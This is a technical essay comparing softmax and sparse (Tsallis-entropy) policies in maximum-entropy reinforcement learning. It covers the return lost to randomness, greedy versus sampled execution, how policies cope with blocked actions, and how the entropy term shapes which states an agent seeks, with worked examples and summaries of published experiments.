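Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a softmax over tens of thousands of candidates, and a long answer takes hundreds of these choices. Ari Holtzman and colleagues argued in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that sampling from the full distribution makes text incoherent because the unlikely tokens together have too much probability. If unsuitable tokens had just 1% of the probability at each step, a 300-token answer would contain at least one of them 95% of the time. The paper proposed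 nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%, and rescales them. The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose because a language model first learns its probabilities by predicting text. The probability it gives to unlikely tokens partly reflects prediction errors and does not come from an entropy bonus.

### How much return the randomness costs

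The frequency of bad actions does not show how much return they cost. Lee and colleagues and Nachum and colleagues both give a limit on the total loss. The optimal policy under maximum-entropy RL earns at most

α · ln|A| / (1 − γ)

less than the best deterministic policy, where |A| is the number of actions.

The softmax policy maximizes the sum of return and weighted entropy. The best deterministic policy has zero entropy, so its return can exceed the softmax policy's return by at most the softmax policy's weighted entropy. The entropy of one choice is at most ln|A|, so the total discounted entropy over an endless run, before weighting, is at most ln|A|/(1 − γ).

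For a single choice, where γ is 0, the limit and the actual loss in the example at α = 0.1 are as follows.

| Bad actions | Upper limit on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.230 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.691 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.921 | 0.235 |

The limit here is 4 to 15 times the actual loss, so it is not a good prediction of that loss. The two are closer for other values. With one good action and 1,000 bad ones, each worth 0.69 less, the bad actions would together get half the probability, and the loss would be 0.345, half the limit.

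Nachum and colleagues assume that each reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, so the softmax policy's suboptimality can never exceed that maximum divided by 1 − γ. They write that this suboptimality is unbounded as the number of actions grows, but only their upper bound on it grows without limit.

Lee and colleagues checked the limit on a simulated unicycle that had to approach one point and avoid another. They divided its range of actions more and more finely and solved the problem with and without the entropy term. The softmax policy's loss always stayed below the limit and, like the limit, grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of actions.

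But average return is a poor measure of danger. In the first row of the table, about 99% of the loss comes from taking a₂, which is harmless. The bad actions account for only 0.0002 of the loss, so a designer who looked only at return would hardly notice them. If one of those actions wrecked the robot, the designer would also need to know its probability.

### Large penalties and wrong values

The usual way to discourage a dangerous action is to give it a large penalty, which sharply lowers its probability under a softmax policy. In the example, lowering one bad action's value from 0 to −1 cuts its probability by a factor of 22,000, to about one in 780 million. This also reduces its contribution to the expected loss. An action worth Δ less than the best contributes roughly Δ · exp(−Δ/α), which is largest when Δ equals the temperature α and shrinks rapidly beyond it. At α = 0.1, an action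 worth 0.1 less than the best contributes about 800 times as much as one worth 1 less.

If the agent's values are correct, a softmax policy takes the worst actions least often, which is a good reply to the warning by Li and colleagues about "really terrible and dismissible" actions. Many moderately bad actions are a bigger problem than a few disastrous ones.

But the agent has to learn the values, and it learns least about the actions it seldom tries. Overestimating an action's value multiplies the odds of taking it by exp(error/α). Suppose the action truly worth −1 has an estimated value of 0.5, perhaps because a neural network generalized from similar, better actions. At α = 0.1, its probability rises from one in 780 million to about one in 240. An agent that is still training will try the action, see the result and lower its estimate, but it will make real mistakes in the process.

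Estimation errors raise the bad actions' total share even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common, because an overestimate adds more to an exponential than an equal underestimate subtracts. If the errors on the bad actions follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, they multiply the average exponential by exp(s²/(2α²)). For s = 0.2 and α = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4. With 1,000 bad actions, it raises their combined share from 2.7% to roughly 17%.

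An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate does better with errors of this size. If its estimates for a₁ and a₂ are accurate, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 bad actions appears better than a₁ is about 0.03%. With larger errors, at a standard deviation of 0.35, that chance is 88%. If one does appear better, the agent takes a bad action on every visit until it corrects the estimate.

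The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of past data and can't test its estimates. Taricco notes that a highly random policy may then assign probability to actions outside the data, for which the learned values are unreliable. A penalty also doesn't prevent harm that the reward leaves out. If an action damages something the designer forgot to include, the damage doesn't lower the action's value, and a softmax policy may take it as often as a safe one.

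### Lower temperatures and different numbers of actions

Another remedy is to lower the temperature. With 1,000 bad actions and a gap of 1, a temperature of 0.048 is low enough to keep their total probability below one in a million. This does little harm in the running example, since a₂ still has 26% of the probability.

The remedy works less well when the second choice is clearly worse than the first. For the second choice to have 10% of the probability while 1,000 bad actions together have less than one in a million, the gap between the best action and the bad ones must be more than nine times the gap between the best action and the second choice. This hardly matters for announced blocks, but an agent that must get past silent failures needs a fairly likely second choice, so its designer may have to accept some risk from the bad actions.

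At very low temperatures, a computer can round the smallest softmax probabilities to zero. This presumably explains why, in a test by Lee and colleagues with 25 actions, the softmax policy gave only 79% of the actions a non-zero probability at the lowest temperature.

A single temperature is also a poor fit when some states offer many more actions than others. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) analyse this problem in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*. The entropy of a choice can vary between 0 and ln|A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions in state s. A fixed temperature therefore gives the entropy term more influence in states with more actions. They propose dividing the temperature by this range:

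α(s) = τ / ln|A(s)|

where τ is a constant for the whole problem.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that can either take a direct path to the goal or enter a state with n further paths, all equally rewarding. With a fixed temperature, the direct path has probability 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. Under their rule, it has probability 1/3 for any n.

The rule keeps the range of the entropy term constant, but the bad actions' share of the probability still varies. The table below applies the rule to the running example, with τ chosen so that a state with ten actions keeps a temperature of 0.1. The two-action state has one good action, worth 1, and one bad action, worth 0.

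| Actions in the state | Bad share at α = 0.1 everywhere | Temperature under the rule | Bad share under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045% | 0.332 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.023% | 0.100 | 0.023% |
| 1,002 | 2.7% | 0.033 | under 0.00001% |

The rule reduces the probability of bad actions to nearly zero in the state with the most actions, but it makes the bad action about a thousand times as likely in the state with the fewest. That increase would be dangerous where a robot has few options and one of them is fatal. A designer who chooses τ for safety should therefore check the states with few actions as well as those with many.

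Mohammadpour and colleagues tested the rule on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the agent moves through a grid that can have several dimensions, with a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the far corner. It has two actions per dimension, one to move forwards and one to move backwards. With a fixed temperature of 0.4, ordinary soft Q-learning took a very long time to finish once there were more than six dimensions. The entropy reward probably explains this. With six dimensions, and so 12 actions, choosing uniformly at random gives an entropy reward of 0.4 × ln 12 ≈ 0.99 per step, just under the penalty. With 14 actions it gives 1.06, so the agent gains by wandering instead of finishing.

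The second set of tests used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard benchmark. With a fixed temperature, the rule did not lower rewards and often raised them. The researchers also examined SAC's common method of adjusting the temperature automatically, which sets the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions. The entropy of a continuous action can be negative, and it depends on the units. If a one-dimensional action can range only from −0.005 to 0.005, its entropy can't exceed ln 0.01, or about −4.6, so a target of −1 is impossible. The algorithm then keeps raising the temperature because the entropy stays below the target. In the experiments, impossible targets led to very high temperatures, and the agents failed to learn.

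In the third test, the agent built molecules from fragments, and the number of possible additions changed from step to step. With the rule, the agent earned a higher median reward than ordinary soft Q-learning and GFlowNets, a method designed to sample many different high-reward molecules, and it also found many distinct good molecules. Mohammadpour and colleagues explain that ordinary soft Q-learning tends to pass through states with many options. All three tests measure reward, completion time or variety, so they support adjusting the temperature to the number of actions, but they don't show that this reduces dangerous choices.

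### Acting greedily after training

A designer can also train the agent with a stochastic policy and then have it always take the most probable action, which is called greedy execution. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes training a stochastic policy and then switching off its noise for deployment as "fairly common". One reason, according to the paper, is that stochastic policies typically fail to meet the reliability, safety and traceability standards for real-world control.

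Greedy execution always takes the most probable action, which removes the small chance of sampling a bad one. If the program keeps the learned probabilities as a ranking, the agent can still choose the next action in the ranking when it is told that one is unavailable. But a designer who relies on greedy execution for safety can't also claim that sampling protects the agent when an action fails and the agent isn't told.

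For continuous actions, there are conditions under which switching off the noise changes little. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) study policies that add random noise to a deterministic action in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In these problems, the agent must keep certain expected costs, such as collisions, below set limits. They show that removing the noise changes the expected return and each expected cost by at most

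L · σ · √d

where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of action dimensions, and L measures how sharply the outcome can change when the action changes. The guarantee is useful when L is small. For a robot beside a cliff, a tiny change of direction can decide whether it falls, so L may be enormous or the condition may fail altogether. The result also doesn't cover a softmax over separate actions, where the most probable action may have nothing in common with the others.

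*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares greedy and sampled execution of the same policies. Gross and Spieker trained one agent with PPO on each of three simplified games. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a full model of the game, so the results do not depend on a limited number of trial runs.

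| Game and event | Greedy execution | Sampled execution |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaching the goal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding with a falling object | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Avoidance: colliding in fewer than 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In Crazy Climber, the agent never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. The calculation has no time limit, so any chance of a collision that keeps recurring without shrinking towards zero will eventually lead to one. An agent that slips once in a hundred steps and one that slips once in a million would therefore both get a collision probability of 1.00. In Avoidance, which has a short time limit and two moving obstacles, always taking the most probable action makes no difference to two decimal places. This suggests that most collisions there come from a poor policy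 or bad luck, and few from sampling improbable actions.

Greedy execution can also be the less safe option. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, for example, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained agents to manage the engine and battery of a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle. The battery had to end each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. Each agent had to handle 32 trade-offs between six objectives, including reducing fuel use, battery wear and emissions.

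Rownak and colleagues tested a version of PPO that penalises missing the charge target. On a highway route used in training, its sampled runs met the target more than 99.7% of the time. When the policies were run greedily, one of the ten trained agents missed the target on 26 of the 32 trade-offs and another missed it on 30, finishing 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points too low. Their own method replaces the learned value estimates with comparisons between parallel runs. When run greedily on a route that neither method had trained on, it met the target for an average of 26.7 of the 32 trade-offs, compared with 5.1 for the PPO version.

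They prove a limit on how much worse greedy execution can be:

greedy violation ≤ average sampled violation + ½ · C · (total variance of the actions)

The violation is how far the final charge falls outside the permitted range, and C measures how curved the relationship between the actions and the final charge is. If the relationship is a straight line, C is zero and greedy execution does at least as well as the average sampled run. If it is curved, the average result of noisy actions differs from the result of the average action. Suppose each step used charge equal to the square of the action. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would then use an extra 0.01 units per step on average, or 50 units over 5,000 steps. A policy trained with the noise learns to allow for that extra use, and that allowance causes an error when the noise is removed.

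The difference can be even larger with discrete actions. Suppose a policy runs the engine to charge the battery with probability 0.4 at each step, which is just enough to keep the charge steady. Sampled execution runs the engine about 40% of the time, but greedy execution never runs it, and the battery goes flat. The theorem does not cover this case because it treats the sequence of engine starts and stops as fixed. A designer who plans to run a policy greedily needs to test it that way, since good results from sampled runs may not carry over.

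Restricting the agent to safe actions means that safety doesn't have to depend on whether it acts greedily or randomly. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), an agent controls a simulated quadcopter by switching among flight controller settings chosen in advance to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The researchers ran it greedily, with occasional random choices, and with entirely random choices from the safe set. None of the 40 runs ended unsafely or broke a limit. Greedy execution earned the most reward, but the researchers attribute the safety to the restricted set of settings. Forty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so the case for safety depends mainly on how the set was built. Random choice can't pick an unsafe setting if every setting in the set is safe.

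## Policies that give some actions exactly zero probability

Choosing a safe set of actions by hand requires knowing in advance which actions are safe. Lee and colleagues, Nachum and colleagues, and Li and colleagues instead use the learned values to narrow the choice. They keep an entropy bonus but replace Shannon entropy with a measure of randomness that allows exact zeros, so the policy becomes sparse, meaning that it gives some actions zero probability.

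### From Tsallis entropy to the sparsemax policy

In 1988 the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed a family of entropies:

S_q(π) = k/(q − 1) · (1 − Σₐ π(a)^q)

The entropic index q picks out one member of the family, and k is a positive constant. With k = 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. Lee and colleagues use q = 2 and k = ½, which gives

S(π) = ½ (1 − Σₐ π(a)²)

The expression in brackets is the probability that two independent draws from the policy produce different actions. Like Shannon entropy, it is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for a uniform one.

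For a single choice, the objective is now

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + (α/2)(1 − Σₐ π(a)²)

Adding a little probability to action a changes J at the rate Q(a) − απ(a). At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every action that has some probability. Otherwise, moving probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase J. If the common rate is ατ, then π(a) = Q(a)/α − τ. Where this formula gives a negative number, the action isn't worth even a small amount of probability, so it gets none:

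π(a) = max(Q(a)/α − τ, 0)

This is the sparsemax policy. It subtracts a threshold τ from every scaled value and sets any negative result to zero, where τ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same formula applies in problems with more than one state, but the action values then count the Tsallis entropy of later choices as reward.

An action is in the support, meaning it has nonzero probability, only if the gaps between its value and the values of all higher-valued actions add up to less than α. For the second-ranked action, this total is its gap to the best one.

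In the running example at α = 0.1, a₂ is 0.05 below a₁, which is less than α, so it keeps some probability. A bad action has a total gap of 1.00 + 0.95 = 1.95, which is more than α, so it gets none. The scaled values of a₁ and a₂ are 10 and 9.5, so τ = (19.5 − 1)/2 = 9.25, and the policy gives a₁ 75% and a₂ 25%. These probabilities are the same with eight bad actions or 10,000, whereas the softmax policy at this temperature gives 10,000 bad actions a combined 22%.

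The two policies treat a gap in value differently. Under softmax, the gap fixes the ratio of two probabilities. Under sparsemax, it fixes the difference between them, as long as both actions are in the support:

π(a) − π(b) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/α

The designer has a lot of freedom in the example, because any temperature above 0.05 and up to 1.95 keeps a₂ and excludes every bad action. At α = 1.9, the policy splits its choices 51% to 49% between the two good actions. A softmax policy with the same odds between a₁ and a₂ would give the eight bad actions a combined 59% of the probability. Because each bad action has exactly zero probability, the risk of taking one also doesn't build up over thousands of steps.

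### Which entropies produce zeros

Li and colleagues work out which other bonuses have this effect. In their framework, taking an action that has probability x earns a bonus φ(x). For Shannon entropy, φ(x) is −log x, and for the Tsallis entropy above it is ½(1 − x). The bonus must never increase with x, must be zero at x = 1 and must be differentiable. The function

f(x) = x · φ(x)

is the action's contribution to the average bonus. It must be strictly concave, so that its slope f′ falls as x rises.

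The argument used for sparsemax now works in general. At the best policy, Q(a) + αf′(π(a)) has the same value, μ, for every action with some probability. An action gets zero probability when

Q(a) ≤ μ − α f′(0)

so the outcome depends on the slope of f at zero.

For Shannon entropy, the slope with respect to an action's probability x is −log x − 1, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Raising x from zero adds entropy at an unlimited rate but reduces reward at only a finite rate, so even a terrible action gets some probability. For the Tsallis entropy with q = 2, the slope is ½ − x, which is only ½ at zero. If an action's value is low enough, the loss of reward outweighs the entropy bonus at x = 0, so the action gets exactly zero probability.

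A finite slope makes zeros possible, but the temperature must also be low enough, so choosing Tsallis entropy doesn't guarantee a sparse policy. Li and colleagues prove that the policy approaches a uniform one as the temperature goes to infinity, and that it puts all its probability on the best action, or on several if they tie, as the temperature falls to zero. In the unicycle problem of Lee and colleagues, with 25 actions, the sparse policy used 24% of the actions at α = 0.1 and 99% at α = 100.

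Tsallis entropies have a finite slope at zero when q is above 1, but not when q is between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues also find bonuses outside the Tsallis family that can give actions zero probability, such as cos(πx/2) and e − eˣ. The sum of two bonuses with finite slopes also has a finite slope, but adding any amount of Shannon entropy makes the slope infinite. A designer who adds a little Shannon entropy to help exploration therefore gives every dangerous action some probability, though it may be tiny.

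Values of q between 1 and 2 give policies that are less strict than sparsemax. In *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) describe q as a dial between the dense softmax and sparser distributions. They note that q = 1.5 is a popular middle setting in neural networks for language, where researchers call the family "entmax". In the running example, with the scaling used in that literature, q = 1.5 gives a₁ 67% and a₂ 33%, and the bad actions still get exactly zero.

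### The cost in return, and why equal temperatures mislead

The limit on the return that a sparse policy gives up follows from the same argument as the softmax limit. The Tsallis entropy of one choice is at most ½(1 − 1/|A|), which a uniform policy reaches, so the loss is at most

α(|A| − 1) / (2|A|(1 − γ))

This limit approaches α/(2(1 − γ)) as the number of actions grows, while the softmax limit keeps growing with ln|A|. For a single choice at α = 0.1, the sparse limit is 0.045 with ten actions and just under 0.05 with 10,000. The actual loss in the running example is 0.0125 in both cases, because the policy loses reward only when it takes a₂. When Lee and colleagues divided the unicycle's actions ever more finely, the sparse policy's loss levelled off below its limit, as the formula predicts.

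Lee et al. and Li et al. both point out that the sparse limit is always lower than the softmax limit at the same α. But the Tsallis entropy bonus is also weaker at the same α. With ten actions, a uniform policy receives a bonus of 0.45α under Tsallis entropy and 2.30α under Shannon entropy. Part of the sparse policy's advantage at equal α therefore comes from its weaker bonus.

Da Costa and Modenesi warn that researchers scale the Tsallis entropy by different constants k, and that mixing these conventions easily causes errors. If k is 1 instead of ½, the sparse policy at α = 0.1 gives a₁ 62.5% and a₂ 37.5%, almost exactly the same split as the softmax policy.

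A fairer comparison sets the two temperatures so that both policies split probability between the good actions in the same ratio. At α = 0.1, sparsemax makes a₁ three times as likely as a₂, and softmax does the same at a temperature of about 0.0455. Softmax then gives 10,000 bad actions worth 0 a combined probability of about two in a million, so exact zeros improve on it very little. But if there are instead 1,000 bad actions worth 0.80 each, softmax gives them a combined probability of 90%, while sparsemax still gives them none. Exact zeros therefore help most when many actions are moderately bad.

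Nachum and colleagues allow each entropy its own temperature when they compare the limits, and find that softmax can have the better guarantee when there are few actions. One reason is specific to their algorithm, path consistency learning, which trains a policy and a value estimate together to satisfy an equation that should hold along every stretch of experience. Any pair that satisfies the equation is optimal with Shannon entropy, but with Tsallis entropy the policy is only guaranteed to be within α/(1 − γ) of the optimum for the regularised problem. This raises the limit on lost return to (3/2 − 1/|A|) · α/(1 − γ), which is higher than the softmax limit for two or three actions even at equal temperatures.

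### The experiments of 2017 to 2019

The three papers also compare the entropies in experiments, which are now of historical interest. The experiments measure how well an agent learns a fixed task, and no action becomes unavailable in any of them.

Lee and colleagues tested deep Q-learning on two simulated control problems, balancing a pendulum and reaching for a target with an arm. Q-learning needs discrete actions, so they divided the continuous action range at four resolutions. During training, they chose actions with sparsemax, softmax or ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small share of random choices. Combining these three methods with three update rules and three values of α (0.01, 0.1 and 1) gave 27 variants, and DDPG was the 28th. They ran each variant with three random seeds.

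On the pendulum, four of the five best variants chose actions with sparsemax, and sparsemax needed fewer episodes to reach a near-perfect score. On the reaching task, sparsemax did slightly better than ε-greedy, and no softmax variant was among the top five. DDPG did badly on both tasks, which Lee and colleagues attribute to too few episodes. They tested both entropies with the same three values of α, which may not have included a good temperature for softmax. Three seeds are also few for ranking 28 algorithms.

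The effect of the number of actions is clearer in the text tasks of Nachum and colleagues. The agent sees one character at a time, and at each step it chooses where to move, whether to write and which character to write. Depending on the task, it must copy a string, reverse it, remove duplicated characters, write it out three times in alternating directions, or add two numbers. Each correct character earns 1, and a wrong one ends the episode. The number of actions grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. Nachum and colleagues used four vocabulary sizes, tuned α for each algorithm on each task, and ran five seeds.

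Softmax did better with small vocabularies, but its lead shrank as the vocabulary grew, and the sparse version did significantly better with large ones. Nachum and colleagues explain that Shannon entropy explores more, which is useful when a good share of the actions are worth trying and wasteful when few are. Ending the episode after one mistake probably makes the difference larger, because even a small chance of a wrong character at each step makes long strings hard to finish. Each entropy had its own tuned temperature, so this is better evidence than a comparison at equal α.

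They also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Allowing three levels of torque per joint gives 3⁶ = 729 actions, and five levels give 15,625. Over five runs, the sparse version learned faster and earned more reward. The softmax policy's most likely action rarely exceeded an average probability of 0.75, so the robot took some other action on about 250 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. The sparse policy soon became almost deterministic.

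That last result supports the case against softmax, but it weakens the claim that sparse policies keep several good actions. The sparse policy won on HalfCheetah while becoming almost deterministic, which leaves little or no alternative if an action fails. It also did worse than an established method for training deterministic policies, a gap that Nachum and colleagues attribute mainly to the coarse torque levels.

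Li and colleagues compared a wider range of bonuses. In a randomly generated problem with 50 states and ten actions, and in a gridworld with 81 states and four actions, every policy gave all actions some probability at very high temperatures. The cosine bonus kept some probabilities at zero up to higher temperatures than the other bonuses did. They then trained agents on four Atari games, choosing the best of three temperatures for each bonus. Shannon entropy did worse than the Tsallis, cosine and exponential bonuses on every game except Breakout. The cosine bonus did best on Alien and Seaquest, and Tsallis entropy did best on Boxing. But Shannon entropy was the least sensitive to the choice of temperature, which matters to a designer who can't test many temperatures. Li and colleagues don't give the number of seeds per game in the main text.

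Li and colleagues tested continuous control on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with four seeds each. Tsallis entropy beat Shannon entropy at the same temperature and varied less between runs. The exponential bonus nearly matched Tsallis entropy on two tasks but did badly on the other two, and the cosine bonus was too unstable to use. The warning about equal α applies to these comparisons. The algorithm is adapted from SAC, and if it kept SAC's usual Gaussian policy, no action within range had exactly zero density. In that case, the results show that Tsallis entropy can help training but don't test the effect of sparsity.

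### When a sparse policy stops trying good actions

Whether an action gets exactly zero probability depends on its estimated value, which can be wrong. In the running example at α = 0.1, a single overestimated bad action gets a nonzero probability only if its estimate rises above 0.925. If the estimates of 1,000 bad actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that any of them gets a nonzero probability is about 0.2%. A softmax policy would give those actions roughly 17% of the probability in total.

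Sparsemax applies the same threshold to good actions, which start much closer to it. The policy gives a₂ zero probability once its estimated value falls to 0.90, which takes an error of only 0.05. With the same spread of errors, this happens 40% of the time. A softmax agent would still try a₂ occasionally and use the reward to correct its estimate. The sparsemax agent stops trying a₂, so the error can last until another action's estimate changes or the neural network revises a₂'s value indirectly.

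This weakness appeared in later experiments. In *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) write that value-based methods using sparsemax typically perform worse than those using Shannon entropy because they often explore too little. They tested deep Q-learning with sparsemax on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using three seeds. The agent learned Breakout and Space Invaders but learned nothing useful on Seaquest, Asterix and Freeway.

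Zhu and colleagues repaired it by adding a term to the learning update:

β(Q(s, a) − average Q in state s)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, and the policy's probabilities weight the average. The term raises the estimates of actions that are better than average and lowers the others, so errors are less likely to change the ranking. With this term, the sparse agent learned all five games and came close to the best methods in the comparison.

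Zhu and colleagues' repair probably makes the agent worse at coping with a blocked action. They measured the gap between the highest and second-highest action values and confirmed that their method widened it. Sparsemax gives the second action zero probability once that gap reaches the temperature α, so widening the gap removes that action sooner unless the designer also raises α.

A companion paper, *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), addresses another method that works well with softmax but fails with sparsemax. "Munchausen" reinforcement learning adds a multiple of log π(a|s) to the reward, where a is the action taken. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and even when the researchers added a tiny constant to the probabilities, sparsemax agents learned almost nothing on most tasks. The paper replaces the logarithm with a version that matches the Tsallis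 entropy. For q = 2 this is π(a|s) − 1, which stays finite when the probability is zero. Over five seeds, the corrected agent did much better than plain sparsemax on Asterix, Freeway and Seaquest. The paper again attributes the poor results of plain sparsemax to insufficient exploration.

Zhu and colleagues' tests in small grid rooms had mixed results. In an empty room, where the agent had to reach a goal while seeing only part of its surroundings, the corrected sparse agent learned faster than every other method. They suggest that softmax may have slowed the methods that used it by giving probability to useless actions. When the room contained randomly moving obstacles, two softmax-based methods learned faster, which they attribute partly to the diversity of those methods' actions. The obstacles were present throughout training, so this result doesn't show how well the agents would cope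 with an unexpected block.

In some of these tests, the sparse agents also took a completely random action on 1% of steps. In the ten-action example, these random actions alone would create a 0.8% chance of a bad action per step, about 35 times the softmax policy's chance at α = 0.1. A designer can switch off the random actions after training, but a sparse policy that needs them to learn isn't safe during training.

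The 2026 review by da Costa and Modenesi lists more stable learning and the automatic removal of bad actions among the reported benefits of Tsallis entropy in reinforcement learning, but it adds no new experiments on the subject. Da Costa and Modenesi recommend learning q from data instead of fixing it in advance. Their examples come from language models, where learning a separate q for each part of the network has worked well.

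### The second choice under a sparse policy

If a₁ is blocked, a sparse policy has an alternative only if its temperature was high enough to give another action nonzero probability. The table shows the probability of a₂ before the block when there are eight bad actions.

| Temperature | Softmax | Entmax with q = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 37.7% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| 0.06 | 30.3% | 21.8% | 8.3% |
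| 0.04 | 22.3% | 10.4% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 7.6% | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.04, the gap of 0.05 is larger than the temperature, so sparsemax gives a₁ all the probability. Softmax still gives a₂ 22%. Entmax with q = 1.5 fails in the same way as sparsemax, but only once the gap reaches twice the temperature.

Sparsemax drops lower-ranked actions more easily because it adds up their gaps to every better action. Suppose a road network has many slightly different routes, with values of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and so on. At α = 0.1, the fourth route is only 0.06 below the best, but its total gap is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12, which exceeds α. The policy would therefore keep only the first three routes.

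If the agent is told that a₁ is blocked but has stored only the probabilities, it can't rescale them at α = 0.04 because every other action has zero probability. If it has stored the action values, it can remove a₁ and recalculate the sparsemax policy, which gives a₂ all the probability.

Rescaling and recalculating give the same answer with softmax, but they can differ with sparsemax even when some actions in the original support remain available. Suppose a third good action is worth 0.90. At α = 0.1, the original policy excludes it because its total gap, 0.15, exceeds α. After a₁ is blocked, rescaling gives a₂ 100%. Recalculating gives a₂ 75% and the third action 25%, because only one better action remains. A programmer should therefore apply the action mask to the scores before computing the sparsemax threshold.

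Recalculation relies on the values of actions that the policy had excluded, which the agent has had the least reason to try. If the policy is a network that outputs its own scores, a small change in an excluded action's score leaves every probability unchanged, so a gradient that passes only through the probabilities can't improve that score. The agent may have last updated its ranking of the alternatives early in training.

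When an action fails silently, a sparse policy can do better than softmax or a deterministic policy if its temperature is above the gap between a₁ and a₂. If a₁ fails at α = 0.1, sparsemax takes four draws on average to choose a different action, which is always a₂. With 10,000 bad actions, softmax takes about two draws, but the action it chooses is bad 43% of the time. At α = 0.04, sparsemax repeats a₁ forever, while softmax chooses a different action in four or five draws on average, and that action is almost never bad.

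A block can also remove every action in the support. If a₁ and a₂ are both unavailable, a sparse policy that stores only probabilities has no available action to choose from at any temperature up to 1.95. If the agent recalculated the policy from the values, it would choose evenly among the bad actions, as a rescaled softmax policy would. When bad actions are dangerous, an empty support is more useful than an even choice among them, because a program can detect it and stop the machine, ask a person or plan again.

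## How the entropy term changes which situations the agent seeks

The earlier comparisons between softmax and sparse policies mostly concern what an agent does in a given state. In maximum-entropy RL, the entropy term also influences which states the agent seeks, because the entropy of later choices counts as reward. This can lead the agent away from danger, towards states where many actions are safe, but it can also lead it towards states where it has many actions and none of them is good.

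### What a spare option is worth

In the one-state problem, the largest possible value of the objective was α ln Z. The same formula gives the value of any state in a longer problem, with the soft action values in place of the fixed ones:

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

If a state has k actions worth v each, and its other actions are bad enough to ignore, the sum is k · exp(v/α) and

V(s) = v + α ln k

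At α = 0.1, having 100 equally good actions instead of one adds 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 to a state's value. Ignoring discounting, an agent that counts future entropy is therefore indifferent between a state with one action worth 1.00 and a state with 100 actions worth 0.54 each. An agent with an entropy bonus only on its present choice compares 1.00 with 0.54 and chooses the first state about 100 times as often as the second.

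An agent in a state with several good actions can lose one and carry on, but the entropy term's bonus for such states doesn't depend on how likely that loss is. Suppose a route earns 1 and is blocked 10% of the time, and the agent learns of the block before choosing. Adding a second, independent route with the same reward and risk raises the expected reward by 0.09, from 0.90 to 0.99. If blocks occur 1% of the time, the gain is only 0.0099. The entropy term adds α ln 2, or 0.069 at α = 0.1, in both cases. It adds the same amount if the two routes are neighbouring lanes of one road, which a single accident would close together.

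### A path along a cliff

Cliff walking is a standard teaching example in reinforcement learning, and a small version can be solved by hand. An agent at a fork can reach its goal in four steps along the edge of a cliff or in six steps inland. Each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. The agent has four moves at every step. Inland, all four take it one step closer to the goal. On the edge, three do, and the fourth takes it over the cliff, which gives a reward of −30 and ends the run.

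An agent that never slips takes the edge path, which has a total penalty of 4, compared with 6 for the inland path. If the agent slips on 10% of its steps and makes a uniformly random move, each step on the edge carries a 2.5% chance of falling, and the average penalty for the edge path rises to about 6.6. An agent that takes its own slips into account goes inland.

A maximum-entropy agent also goes inland if its temperature is high enough, though falls have little to do with it. A fall is so costly that the softmax policy almost never chooses it at the temperatures that matter here. What the agent loses on the edge is one of its four options. The values of the two paths are very nearly

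edge: −4 + 4α ln 3

inland: −6 + 6α ln 4

They are equal at α = 2/(6 ln 4 − 4 ln 3) ≈ 0.51. The agent prefers the edge below that temperature and the inland path above it.

The agent collects 3.92α more entropy reward on the inland path than on the edge path. Only 1.15α of this comes from having four safe moves instead of three on each of four steps. The other 2.77α comes from the two additional steps, and the agent would collect it on any longer path, safe or not.

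An early paper on this effect used an objective that avoids the second part. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced an algorithm called G-learning, which penalises the policy's distance from a fixed reference policy. With a uniform reference, a state where k of n actions are good has the value

V(s) = v − α ln(n/k)

The extra term is zero when every action is good and negative otherwise, so a longer path gets no bonus for its length. In the example, the inland path has a value of −6 at any temperature and the edge path has a value of −4 − 1.15α, so the agent switches to the inland path as α rises past about 1.74. The table gives the probability of going inland under each objective.

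| Temperature | Entropy as reward | Penalty for distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.30 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.51 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.70 | 74% | 15% |
| 1.74 | 94% | 50% |

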